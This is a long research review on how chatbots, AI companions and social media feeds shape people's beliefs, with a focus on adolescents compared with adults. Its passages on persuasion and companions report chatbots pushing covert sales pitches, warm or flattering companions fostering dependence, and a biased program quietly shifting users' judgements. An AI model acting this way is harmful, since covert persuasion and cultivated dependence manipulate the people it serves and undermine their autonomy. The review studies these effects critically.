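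One reason may be that people can mistake a chatbot's warmth for memory. Among people whose chatbot remembered nothing, those with a warm version rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a cold one.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with newer technology in *Tailored to you*. They asked 992 people to seek relationship advice from a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some chatbots received summaries of earlier conversations, some received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and some had no information about the user. They found that people's views of the AI's competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Personalisation had some effect on how people sought advice and what they shared about themselves.

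Everyone in that trial talked to a chatbot every day, so the effect of repeated use was measured as a change over time, without a comparison group of people who didn't use one. Five days may also be too short for a chatbot's memory to matter much. The chatbots in this trial had at most four earlier conversations to draw on, while a companion someone has used for two years could bring up a past breakup or bereavement.

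### Small biases that grow

The month-long trials measured attachment and beliefs about AI. Researchers have also tested whether people gradually absorb an AI's mistakes. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

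The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on those answers, and its output was "more sad" 65% of the time. A program can exaggerate a bias like this when its training data are unreliable. If the answers were random except that 53% happened to be "sad", the faces would be useless for predicting them, and the best strategy would be choosing "sad" every time, which would be right 53% of the time. When the researchers trained the program on such answers, it chose "sad" every time. When they trained it on almost perfect answers with the same bias, the bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

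A new group of 50 people then judged faces alongside the biased program. For each set of faces, they gave their own answer, saw the program's, and could then change theirs. Before working with the program, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with it, the share of "more sad" among their first answers rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. They gave these first answers before seeing the program's answer for that set, so they weren't just copying it but had started to judge the faces, and perhaps to see them, more as the program did.

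People who saw other people's answers instead of the program's showed no such drift, partly because those answers were less biased. How the answers were labeled also mattered. When the researchers presented the program's answers as another person's, the share of "more sad" answers rose only to 55.3%.

To test whether people notice an algorithm's influence, Glickman and Sharot had 120 people estimate what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. Each person worked with three algorithms: one was accurate, one guessed about 25 points too high, and one made random errors. The biased algorithm raised people's own estimates by about 2 points, and the accurate one reduced their errors. By the researchers' measures, these two effects were equally strong, but people said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

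This is good evidence that people underestimate a biased system's influence, though it doesn't show that they thought it had none. In a further experiment, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm, and their bias grew by about a point with each of five blocks. These results come closer than anything in the month-long trials to showing that bias can build up without people noticing. However, the awareness results and the growing bias come from separate groups, and each experiment lasted only one session.

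The tasks were also unusually favourable to the AI. People don't have strong opinions about moving dots and had little way of checking who was right, so trusting a computer may have been sensible. One experiment used a more familiar kind of judgement. People picked which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager, then saw pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Each set of pictures appeared for 1.5 seconds. Afterwards, people picked a white man 38% of the time, up from 32%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the share fell from 28% to 27%.

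### What is left when the exposure ends

If an influence faded overnight, it would have to be renewed every day to matter. Glickman and Sharot didn't test how long their effects lasted, and Kirk and colleagues stopped measuring when the four weeks of conversations ended. The best evidence on how long such effects last comes from people who talked once with a persuasive chatbot and answered the same questions again later.

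| Conversation | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats talk to a chatbot about how Republicans think | 1 week | 21% |
| A chatbot tries to change people's moral judgements | 2 weeks | no sign of fading |
| GPT-4o argues about a British political issue | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| An AI argues for a British policy | 5 to 10 months | about 14% |

In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats talked with a chatbot for five minutes, either about Republicans' views on the environment or about cats and dogs. The conversation about Republicans made participants feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of this effect was gone within a week. Beliefs about a policy may last longer than feelings about a group, because people can remember an argument after the mood of a conversation has passed.

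Larger studies nearly always find that the effect fades somewhat, but *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that the difference between a persuasive chatbot and a neutral one was, if anything, slightly larger after two weeks than straight after the conversation. The later comparison included only about 45 people, the researchers had removed two outliers, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.043), so the study needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

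*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest follow-up. Its AI systems shifted British people's views on policy more than champion debaters did, even though the debaters had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. The AI's effect was 12.9 points on a 100-point scale right after the conversation and 1.9 points when the researchers asked again five to ten months later.

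A remainder of 1.9 points sounds negligible, but it is more than a steady rate of fading would leave. In the earlier experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 39% of the effect survived the first month. If 39% of what was left survived each further month, the share remaining after five months would be

0.39⁵ ≈ 0.009, or less than 1%

The actual figure was about 14%. The two experiments used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that persuasion fades quickly at first and then much more slowly. Belief in repeated trivia statements follows a similar pattern.

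If a small part of each conversation's effect lasts for months, daily conversations could in theory add up to a large effect. That would require the tenth conversation on a topic to persuade people about as much as the first, and nobody has shown that it does. People's political views hardly moved in the eight-week covert persuasion experiment, which is evidence against such a buildup.

Nobody has yet checked whether people who spent a month with a warm chatbot still miss it, or still think AI might be conscious, a few months after it is gone. That would be the most useful measurement to add for companions. It is also unclear how far any of these results apply to younger users, because none of the trials reports results for adolescents. Kirk's and Guingrich's teams recruited only adults, and the average age in each of Glickman and Sharot's groups was between 28 and 41.

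## Are adolescents easier to influence than adults?

Adolescents in Britain are more likely than adults to use chatbots, according to *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) by Ofcom, the communications regulator. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 81% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used one in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) gives the 81% figure for internet users aged 8 to 17, so it's unclear whether it includes children under 11. Among the children who used chatbots, 35% did so every day, 53% used them for schoolwork, and 9% for company or someone to talk to.

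Adolescents' higher use of chatbots would matter even if they were no easier to influence than adults. If a slanted chatbot swayed the same share of its users at every age, it would sway about 1.27 times as large a share of adolescents as of adults (81 ÷ 64). There is much less evidence on whether a single conversation also influences an adolescent more than it influences an adult.

### How many young people have an AI companion?

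Estimates of how many young people have used AI companions range from less than a tenth to a third, mostly because the surveys asked about different things. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% said they had used AI as a companion. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a report from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that only 8% of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 had ever used an AI companion.

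Gallup's respondents were older, but the two surveys also used different definitions. Gallup relied on how people described their own use. Herbert and colleagues sorted apps by how companies market them, so a girl who confides in ChatGPT every night counts as an "assistant" user. Their survey also asked what children did with the apps, so several definitions can be applied to the same children. The last two figures in the table are based on the answers of the 79% who had used any of these apps.

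| Definition | Share of Australian children aged 10 to 17 |
|---|---|
| Has used an app marketed as a companion | 8% |
| Has used any chatbot to hang out or chat together | about 13% |
| Has used any chatbot for a personal or social purpose | about 43% |

The first definition is too narrow for studying influence, since people can get attached to a chatbot whatever its maker intended. The last is too broad, because it includes a child who once asked a chatbot about a sore knee. Some definitions are even looser. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports on Americans aged 9 to 12, and its category would include a child who asked for help with fractions.

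### Following other people's judgements

The clearest age comparison comes from two studies at London's Science Museum. In *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence* (Knoll, Magis-Weinberg and colleagues, 2015), 563 visitors aged 8 to 59 rated how risky everyday situations were, such as crossing the street on a red light, on a scale from 0 to 10. For two seconds, they then saw a rating that supposedly came from a group of teenagers or a group of adults, but that a computer had picked at random. They then rated the same situation again.

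The researchers estimated how far people moved towards the rating they had seen:

second rating ≈ first rating + s × (group's rating − first rating)

If s is 0, the group has no influence, and if s is 1, people adopt its rating entirely. The last column of the table shows an example in which someone gives a rating of 4 and then sees an 8.

| Age | s | Second rating in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 0.33 | 5.3 |
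| 12–14 | 0.27 | 5.1 |
| 15–18 | 0.18 | 4.7 |
| 19–25 | 0.12 | 4.5 |
| 26–59 | 0.07 | 4.3 |

Influence shifted young adolescents more than twice as far as people in their early twenties, and almost four times as far as older adults. Susceptibility was highest in children and fell steadily with age, so a 17-year-old was closer to a 22-year-old than to a 12-year-old.

The 12- to 14-year-olds were also the only group that moved further towards teenagers' ratings than towards adults'. Knoll and colleagues suggest that people this age care especially about being accepted by their peers. But the difference was small, as the coefficients in their model imply that these adolescents moved about 29% of the way towards teenagers' ratings and 25% of the way towards adults'.

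The second study, *Age-related differences in social influence on risk perception* (Knoll, Leung and colleagues, 2017), repeated the task with 590 new visitors. Social influence again declined with age, but this time 15- to 18-year-olds didn't differ significantly from young adults. Teenagers' ratings had extra influence on younger participants only when the teenagers rated a situation as *more* dangerous than the participant had, so in this experiment the extra peer influence made young people more cautious. The researchers think this is because teenagers are stereotyped as risk-takers, which makes it more convincing when they call something dangerous.

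Part of the age difference may have a less worrying explanation. An 11-year-old knows less than a 40-year-old about the danger of climbing on a roof, and it's sensible to rely on other people's opinions when you know little. Some children may also have taken the second question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. The task can't separate these possibilities, and the researchers didn't ask whether people realised how far they had moved. Everyone saw the other rating and was told whose it was, so many may have changed their answer deliberately.

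Feeds contain a lot of similar information, such as like counts and comments, and young adolescents might give it more weight than adults do. The result is harder to extend to chatbots, because a chatbot is neither a teenager nor an adult and usually gives reasons rather than a number.

### Learning from likes

A like is a small reward, and people who respond more strongly to rewards might be easier for a platform to train. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* modeled this process mathematically but had no information about users' ages. *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* (Da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) used the model to compare adolescents with adults.

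The model treats a person on Instagram a bit like an animal looking for food. Posting brings likes but takes effort, and the person gradually adjusts how long they wait between posts. In simplified form:

new usual wait = old usual wait + α × (change in latest wait) × (surprise)

The surprise is how much better or worse the latest post did than the person had come to expect, after allowing for effort. If somebody posts sooner than last time and gets more likes than expected, the change in waiting time is negative and the surprise is positive, so their usual wait gets shorter. The learning rate α sets how strongly they react.

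Da Silva Pinho and colleagues fitted the model to 1.7 million posts by 7,718 adolescents and 8,895 adults in their thirties, whose ages they had to estimate. The adolescents' average learning rate was 44% higher than the adults', but people of the same age differed so much that the gap was only 0.08 standard deviations. If learning rates followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen adolescent would have a higher one than a randomly chosen adult about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the two groups were the same.

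A higher learning rate should also make adolescents post more eagerly when likes come in and lose interest faster when they don't. In these data, adolescents posted less often than adults, every 2.2 days on average compared with every 1.3, even though they got about twice as many likes per post.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 92 people aged 16 to 20 and 102 people in their thirties, who spent 14 minutes posting memes on an imitation of a social media site. Posts got around 30 likes each at first, and later between 6 and 18. When the likes dropped, the younger group's mood fell roughly twice as much as the older group's, although the evidence for a difference is modest (p = 0.036). The drop in likes didn't change how quickly either group posted.

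The studies measured how often people posted and how they felt, not whether they changed their minds. Caring about likes might still make an adolescent more willing to say what gets them, and someone who repeats an opinion for approval may come to believe it. A recommender would have some control over this, since it determines how many people see a post.

### Recognising an attempt to persuade

Adolescents might also be easier to influence if they are slower to recognise when someone is trying to influence them. Marketing researchers call this ability *persuasion knowledge*, and they have studied it in children mostly through television advertising. Children first learn to tell an advertisement from a programme. By about age eight, many can explain that an advertisement is meant to sell something, but their understanding of how it tries to do so keeps developing into adolescence.

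By that account, most 15-year-olds should recognise an ordinary advertisement in a feed. A chatbot that praises one product and says little about the others is much harder for them to recognise as advertising, but it is hard for adults too. Most adults in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues missed the sales pitch, so adolescents can't do much worse. Inexperience should matter most for persuasion that is obvious to adults but not to a 13-year-old, such as a paid endorsement by a favourite creator.

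Recognizing persuasion doesn't guarantee protection from it either. A child may know that an advertisement is trying to sell a toy and still want the toy. To resist, the child has to remember this at the right moment and care enough to act on it. Adults often fail at this too. When Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned writers that an autocomplete was biased, the warning didn't reduce the autocomplete's effect on their opinions.

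Surveys are a poor way to compare adolescents with adults. In Australia, 13% of the children who had used an AI assistant or companion told Herbert and colleagues that one had tried to control them in some way. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 22% of adult users in the United States said they had felt manipulated. Adults may be better at noticing influence, but the surveys also differed in wording ("control" versus "manipulation") and country, and the two groups may use different products. People who didn't notice an influence couldn't report it in either survey, so a low figure could mean that there was little manipulation or that much of it went unnoticed.

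### Children and robots

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment comparing how children and adults respond to pressure from machines. The experiment adapted a test by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people say aloud which of three lines is as long as a target line after hearing several others answer. The right answer is easy to see, but on 12 of the 18 trials the others have agreed to give the same wrong answer.

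Sixty adults did the task alone, with three human actors, or with three small humanoid robots. The robots blinked, turned to look at the screen and sometimes glanced at the participant after answering. On trials where the actors or robots gave wrong answers, adults made more mistakes with the actors than alone. The robots had no such effect.

The researchers then tested 43 children aged 7 to 9, either alone or with the robots. These children did make more mistakes when the robots were wrong, and 74% of their mistakes matched the robots' answer. That figure needs some care, because there were two wrong lines to choose from, so careless mistakes would match the robots about half the time. A match of 74% is what you would expect if roughly half the mistakes came from conformity and the rest were random:

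0.48 + (0.52 ÷ 2) = 0.74

When the robots were right, the children did at least as well as children who worked alone, so the robots weren't simply distracting them.

We can't conclude much about adolescents from this result, because nobody between 10 and 17 took part. The groups were also small, with about 20 people in each. No children did the task with human actors, so we don't know whether the robots influenced them as much as other children would have. Adults may also have seen the 58-centimetre robots as toys, while eight-year-olds saw them as playmates. Vollmer and colleagues point out that adults might conform to bigger robots, and that the children may have been deferring to the adult who introduced the robots.

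Some children may also have seen the right line but said the wrong one aloud because they didn't want to be the odd one out. That would be open social pressure, which a teenager alone with a phone probably feels much less.

The experiment also doesn't show that machines can't influence adults. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, adults gradually took on a program's bias when they judged faces, where the right answer was hard to see. Adults may resist a machine when they can tell that it's wrong.

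### Who prefers a chatbot that acts like a friend?

*I am here for you* (2025), a study of adolescents and their parents, compares a *relational* chatbot, which speaks like someone who cares about the user and will stay around, with a *transparent* one, which makes clear that it is a machine. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026), which reviews the study, reports that adolescents found the relational style more attractive. The attraction seemed stronger among those who had worse relationships with family and friends and were more stressed and anxious.

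Surveys of actual use show a similar pattern. Herbert and colleagues found that 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used a companion app, compared with 7% of children without any disability or diagnosis. Among teenagers, 27% of those who were gay, bisexual or otherwise sexually diverse had used one, compared with 8% of those who were straight, though the first group included only 96 teenagers. In a British survey that Neugnot-Cerioli cites, 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said talking to a chatbot felt like talking to a friend, as did 50% of those with special educational needs or certain health conditions.

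Parents may often not know that their child has used a companion app. In the Australian survey, only 43% of parents whose child had used one knew about it, compared with 85% of parents whose child had used an AI assistant.

However, a preference for warmth doesn't make someone persuadable. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, adults also liked the warmer chatbots, at least at first, and in *Personalized to Persuade* an assistant's warmth didn't persuade adults by making them trust it more. These findings do suggest that a lonely or anxious adolescent is more likely to choose a chatbot that behaves like a friend, and so to spend time with one. If such chatbots turn out to be persuasive, their influence would fall mostly on a minority of adolescents.

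### From the brain to persuasion

People who think adolescents are especially vulnerable often point to brain development. The usual argument, as Neugnot-Cerioli sets it out, is that the systems that respond to reward and emotion mature earlier than the prefrontal systems that support self-control and planning. On this view, adolescents can reason well in calm situations but take more risks when friends are watching or an immediate reward is available. A chatbot that is always available and agreeable could exploit this imbalance.

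The first part of the argument has a lot of research behind it. The step to persuasion is doubtful, for several reasons.

Much of the evidence is about taking risks, such as driving dangerously with friends in the car, which is different from changing one's mind about immigration or deciding which book to buy. If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying many facts, as Hackenburg and colleagues found for adults, a political conversation may be closer to the calm situations in which adolescents reason well. That may not be true of more emotional conversations, such as a midnight argument about whether to forgive a friend.

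In both museum studies, susceptibility was highest in 8- to 11-year-olds, which also contradicts what the imbalance predicts. If susceptibility came from a reward system that had developed ahead of self-control, it should be highest in adolescence, when the gap between the two is widest.

Brain scans don't settle whether adolescents are easier to influence than adults. *Media use and brain development during adolescence* reports that getting likes increases activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, in children, adolescents and adults alike, so seeing this response in a teenager doesn't show that teenagers are different. Some of the best-known studies couldn't have shown a difference because each scanned only one age group. *The Developing Brain in the Digital Era* describes the first experiment to imitate social media inside a scanner, in which 34 adolescents and no adults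 looked at photos with many or few likes. In the study by da Silva Pinho and colleagues, the brain data came from people aged 18 to 24.

One brain-scanning study, *Neural correlates of social influence on risk perception during development* (Knoll, Gaule and colleagues), included both adolescents and adults. Girls aged 12 to 14 changed their risk ratings to match other people's more than women aged 23 to 29 did. The evidence that the girls were easier to influence comes from these ratings. A difference in their brains might help explain the result but couldn't have established it.

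Sensitivity to feedback could also help adolescents. Neugnot-Cerioli argues that disagreement and embarrassment teach them to revise their beliefs, and that adolescents may benefit more than other people from well-designed support. On this view, a flattering chatbot is dangerous more because it deprives adolescents of useful corrections than because they believe everything it tells them.

### Wary adolescents

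Many young people are lukewarm about AI. In the Gallup survey, nearly half of those in the United States, Britain and Canada had used it no more than a few times in the past month. In most countries, young people who had used AI as a companion were more likely to give it a medium rating than a high or low one. Gault reports that almost half of these users in Australia rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. It is hard to attribute such a large difference between countries to the adolescent brain.

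McClain (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, found that young adults were more likely than older Americans to think AI would be bad for society and for them personally. The finding is about adults, so 14-year-olds may feel differently. People who are suspicious of AI in general also don't necessarily notice what a particular chatbot is doing, and someone who worries about AI's effect on the job market can still accept its suggestion for how to end a sentence.

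Lemaire and colleagues found in France that repeating headlines, at least, seems to increase their credibility about as much for young adolescents as for young adults.

### The missing comparison

None of the studies described here exposed adolescents and adults to the same covertly persuasive chatbot or altered feed and then measured who changed their mind and who noticed the influence. The museum studies compared age groups but used visible ratings, and the robot study tested influence by robots but did not include adolescents. The bookshop and autocomplete experiments measured both persuasion and awareness, but only in adults.

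Researchers could run the bookshop experiment with 13- to 17-year-olds as well as adults. They would have to randomly assign people in each age group to a neutral or persuasive chatbot, then compare how much the persuasive one changed each group's choices. Comparing only what adolescents and adults chose wouldn't work, because the two groups like different books. The question about bias would need the same comparison, in case adolescents are more likely to say yes whichever chatbot they use.

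Such a study would need a lot of people. Suppose that 1,000 adults are just enough to detect an effect of a given size. To detect an effect that is half as large again in adolescents, the researchers have to measure a gap half the size of the original effect, and the uncertainty of both groups counts against them. With equal groups, they would need

1,000 × 2² × 2 = 8,000 people of each age

A study with a few hundred participants could easily miss a real difference between age groups, so findings of "no significant difference," including the one for repeated headlines, are not strong evidence that no difference exists.

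An experiment that secretly steers minors raises ethical problems, but they needn't rule it out. In the museum studies, children saw made-up ratings with their parents' consent and an ethics committee's approval. Being misled about a free book would be similarly harmless.

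## What has long use been shown to change in adolescents?

Researchers know far more about what feeds show teenagers than about how feeds affect their thinking. Several teams have opened accounts for fictional teenagers and recorded the videos that appeared. Fewer have followed real teenagers for a year and measured what they want or believe, and in those studies it is hard to separate the feed's influence from the tastes that shaped it.

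### What turns up in a teenager's feed

*Normalizing toxicity* (Regehr, Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025) examines how boys come across misogynistic videos. The researchers interviewed ten young people who had seen or engaged with such material, then used the interviews to invent four TikTok users. One was lonely, for example, and another was interested in bodybuilding and dating advice. In August and September 2023, the researchers watched TikTok as each character for an hour a day over seven days. When a video suited the character, they played it to the end, but they never liked, commented or searched. After five days, the share of misogynistic videos had risen from 13% to 56%.

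That is a big change from watch time alone, but the characters' listed interests partly explain it. The lonely user's included videos about male victimhood, and the bodybuilder's included men's rights. Watching those videos to the end was a signal for TikTok's software to offer more. The researchers also recorded only videos that suited the character, so the 56% appears to be a share of those rather than of the whole feed. In two of the four feeds, milder videos about topics such as "how women think" began to replace the openly misogynistic ones after the fifth day.

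Regehr and colleagues describe a form of undetected accumulation in teenagers, writing that users "microdose" on increasingly toxic material and that the effect is at first unnoticeable. Their experiment can't test this idea because its users were invented and had no opinions for a feed to change. Some of the ten interviewees described how recommended videos had drawn them in, so they had noticed the effect at least in hindsight. The researchers found the interviewees through online forums where misogynistic material circulated, so the interviews leave out boys who saw the same videos and lost interest.

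Newer audits test whether platforms protect younger users. In *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues (2025) opened accounts for 13-year-olds and 18-year-olds on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, and judged 3,000 videos by hand. They considered 15% of the videos YouTube recommended to the younger accounts harmful, compared with 8.17% for the older ones. If YouTube protected children more strictly, the younger accounts' share should be lower.

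Saffari and Pierri (2026) found a different pattern in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*. They registered accounts with user ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40 in three countries and first scrolled without searching. The table gives the share of videos that were harmful for two of the ages.

| Country | Accounts aged 13 | Accounts aged 19 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 24.5% | 22.5% |
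| Italy | 27.9% | 48.6% |
| Sweden | 23.7% | 38.4% |

In Italy and Sweden, the youngest accounts got fewer harmful videos than the 19-year-olds' accounts, but about a quarter of the videos in their feeds were still harmful. Harmful content ranged from self-harm to gambling, and sexually suggestive content was the most common type. When the researchers searched for harmful topics, 35% to 56% of the results were harmful, with little difference between ages. Afterwards, the share of harmful videos in the feeds returned to roughly its earlier level.

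One search therefore didn't seem to leave an account stuck with similar videos. But these accounts scrolled on after a second or less, so TikTok had very little watch time to learn from. Regehr's characters watched whole videos. A real teenager who spends longer on the search results might see a longer-lasting change.

The percentages are also rough. Each is based on about 150 videos, which gives a margin of error of around 7 percentage points. An AI model labelled the videos, and its agreement with native speakers was 0.42, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. When the model was given whole videos instead of eight still frames, it labelled 3 to 12 percentage points more of them as harmful.

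Audits also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits and got substantially different results. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), which examines harmful teenage videos on the Chinese apps Douyin and Kwai, warns that platforms easily spot crude fake accounts, which then yield unrepresentative data. The audits do show that a teenager could come across a lot of unpleasant material without looking for it, but they can't show what the teenager would think of it.

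### Wanting the body on the screen

Researchers have tracked teenagers' preferences over time most carefully in studies of body image. Someone who *internalises* a body ideal adopts it as their own goal, and agrees with statements such as "I want my body to look like theirs". If a feed could teach teenagers to want something, body ideals would be a likely place to see it.

Kvardova, Machackova and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Beauty Standards on Social Media*, surveyed 2,500 Czech adolescents aged 11 to 16 in June 2021, then again six months and a year later. They asked how much the teenagers saw, posted and liked content about getting an attractive body. Those who did so more than others had internalised beauty ideals more (r = 0.47), but they weren't more dissatisfied with their bodies (r = −0.02).

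The researchers then looked at change within each person. Their method splits every answer into two parts:

answer = the teenager's usual level + the departure from it in that survey

Kvardova and colleagues did not find that teenagers who engaged with more appearance content than usual wanted the ideal body more than usual six months later, as would be expected if such content instils ideals. They did find the reverse link. Teenagers who wanted the ideal body more than usual in the second survey engaged with more appearance content than usual by the third, but this link was weak (p = 0.042) and didn't appear between the first two surveys.

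This is better evidence than a single survey, but it could miss a real influence in two ways. A wish that grew after a week of gym videos and faded within a month would not show up in a survey six months later. And if a feed kept a boy's ideals high for the whole year, that would be counted as his usual level. Only 1,102 of the original 2,500 answered the third survey, which makes small effects harder to find.

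An earlier study reached a different conclusion. In an abstract for the *ANZAED 2021 Hybrid Conference*, Jarman, Marques and colleagues (2021) reported surveying 1,911 adolescents of the same ages three times within a year. Heavier social media use predicted that teenagers would later internalise thin ideals and compare themselves with others more, which in turn predicted lower satisfaction with their bodies. But Kvardova and colleagues point out that earlier studies didn't separate changes within a person from stable differences between people. If some teenagers always use social media a lot and always care a lot about being thin, their use can look like the cause of their ideals when neither is changing.

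Research on TikTok has a similar gap between surveys and follow-ups. The review *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* counts 14 papers that link TikTok use to negative body image, but in a study that followed girls over time, use didn't predict internalised ideals. Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026) explain in *TikTok and Eating Disorders* that this study's 229 participants were too few to reliably detect changes within individuals. They also describe experiments in which young women felt worse about their bodies and internalised thin ideals more right after watching TikTok videos. Together, these results could mean that the effect is short-lived, or that it lasts but the follow-up study was too small to detect it.

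### One correlation, two explanations

Teenagers' beliefs can match the videos in their feeds either because the feed instilled the beliefs or because the teenagers already held them. For example, a hypothetical survey of 1,000 teenagers might find that those who believe women care only about men's looks see more videos saying so. The survey alone would not show whether the belief or the videos came first.

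| Feed | Hold the belief | Don't hold it | Share who hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full of such videos | 210 | 140 | 60% |
| Few such videos | 90 | 560 | 14% |

Teenagers with the slanted feed are more than four times as likely to hold the belief as those without it. The correlation is 0.48, almost the same as between appearance activity and body ideals in the Czech study. This table could arise in at least two ways.

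In the first case, the feed changes nobody's mind. Before opening the app, 300 of the teenagers hold the belief, and 70% of them end up with the slanted feed because they linger on videos that agree with them. Of the 700 who don't hold the belief, only 20% get the slanted feed, perhaps because they watch a lot of dating advice. That gives 210 believers and 140 others with the slanted feed.

In the second case, the feed causes all of the difference. Only about 138 teenagers hold the belief at the start, and 350 teenagers chosen at random get the slanted feed. Around 48 of those 350 already hold the belief, and the videos persuade another 162, for a total of 210 believers, as in the first case.

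The first case is reverse causation, because the belief leads teenagers to the videos. It is also self-selection, because what teenagers watch shapes their feeds. A survey taken before anyone used the app would help tell the cases apart, since it would find 300 believers in the first and 138 in the second. In real life, it still couldn't rule out other causes that arise at the same time as the videos, such as new friends.

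Random assignment would solve this, as it did in the experiments that rearranged adults' feeds on X, but none of the long-term studies of teenagers described here used it.

Real feeds probably involve some of both. Griffiths and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of more than a million TikTok videos in data donated by users. People with eating disorders were slightly more likely than others to engage actively with dieting videos, but much more likely to receive them. The software seems to respond to small signs of interest, such as a longer pause, and amplify them. In *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, one young person thought that liking a video about eating disorder recovery had led to videos about disordered eating that they couldn't get rid of. An existing concern can shape a feed, and the feed could then make that concern worse.

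### Misogyny at school

There is even less evidence on whether feeds change boys' attitudes to women. *Digital Media Use and Psychosocial Health among Adolescent Boys and Young Men* (Nagata, Low and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the "manosphere", a loose group of online communities that mix misogyny with topics such as fitness and dating, and finds limited data on how this content directly affects boys. Most of the concern comes from teachers, many of whom report that boys praise misogynistic influencers or make sexist remarks to girls and female staff.

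Teachers see behaviour that an audit can't capture, but they can only guess at its cause. One school leader told Regehr and colleagues that the link with social media was "definitely significant", because each year more than 80% of pupils had access to such material. But access that widespread can't explain why some boys talk this way and others don't.

In *Out with the new, in with the old*, a study of an all-boys' school, some pupils openly endorsed manosphere ideas and named figures such as Andrew Tate as role models. The researchers don't think these boys were just joking, but caution that views at this age may still be forming and may depend on the situation. The study didn't compare the boys' opinions before and after they found these influencers.

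Official advice can sound more certain than the research. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, tells parents in *Influencers, ideology and impact* that repeated exposure can influence attitudes and beliefs, "often gradually rather than dramatically". This is plausible, because repetition makes claims seem truer, but the advice cites no study that measured such a change in teenagers.

### The feed as a mirror

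Many teenagers seem to regard their feed as an accurate picture of who they are. A researcher writing in The Conversation describes interviews with 13- to 17-year-olds who liked having a feed full of things they agreed with and thought it reflected them well. When something didn't fit, such as a "nasty" or hypermasculine video, they blamed a glitch or an accidental tap and said they scrolled past it.

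In the group interviews reported in *Media literacies, platform imaginaries and mental health influencers*, some young people found it reassuring that TikTok's algorithm seemed to be "listening" to them, while others called it "treacherous". Many knew how to train it by choosing what to watch.

A feed that predicts someone's clicks well will often match their interests, so the teenagers are partly right. But the match could mislead them. Suppose a boy's feed has filled with weightlifting mainly because he watched the first few clips it offered. If he takes the feed as evidence of what he is like, he may decide he is someone who cares about muscles.

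If this happens, it would be a clear example of undetected influence, and the habit of dismissing mismatches as glitches would make it harder to spot. The interviews don't show that it happens. The researcher argues that teenagers are wrong to believe they can scroll past the risks to their identity, but nobody measured how these teenagers saw themselves before their feeds took shape. Researchers could test this by giving teenagers feeds that harmlessly misrepresent their interests, for example by overstating their interest in pottery, and later asking them to describe themselves.

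### Relying on a companion

The same question about identity applies to companion chatbots, and some of their users say they have changed. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, September 2026) analyzes what teenagers apparently write on Reddit about relying on chatbots. The researchers started with 895,600 posts from 260 forums. They used a keyword search to find posts that mentioned things like attachment, distress or overuse, and a language model to pick out those that a 13- to 17-year-old had probably written. This left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Software grouped the quotations into topics, which two of the researchers interpreted.

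Some posts describe benefits. One person tried out different pronouns with a chatbot and found it less awkward than trying them with people. Another practised romantic conversations and then found the courage to tell a crush how they felt. Other users wrote that they had given up sleep and schoolwork, or kept chatting when they should have been studying for exams. One felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew it wasn't real.

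A few posts come close to describing a shift in identity. One user noticed, after taking a step back, that the characters they often played were affecting their behavior and how they saw their own personality. Another wrote that they were starting to resemble their characters more than they liked. These users eventually noticed the change, so posts like theirs can't reveal the unnoticed influence that matters most here.

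Namvarpour and colleagues also can't show how common these experiences are, because their keywords selected posts about problems and their instructions for extracting quotations prioritized dependence and distress. Teenagers who chat with a companion occasionally and think little of it also have little reason to post. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 5% of those the language model attributed to teenagers were mislabelled, and the model missed about a quarter of the posts that did count as teenage. The researchers didn't verify anyone's age, and they don't claim that chatbots caused the problems.

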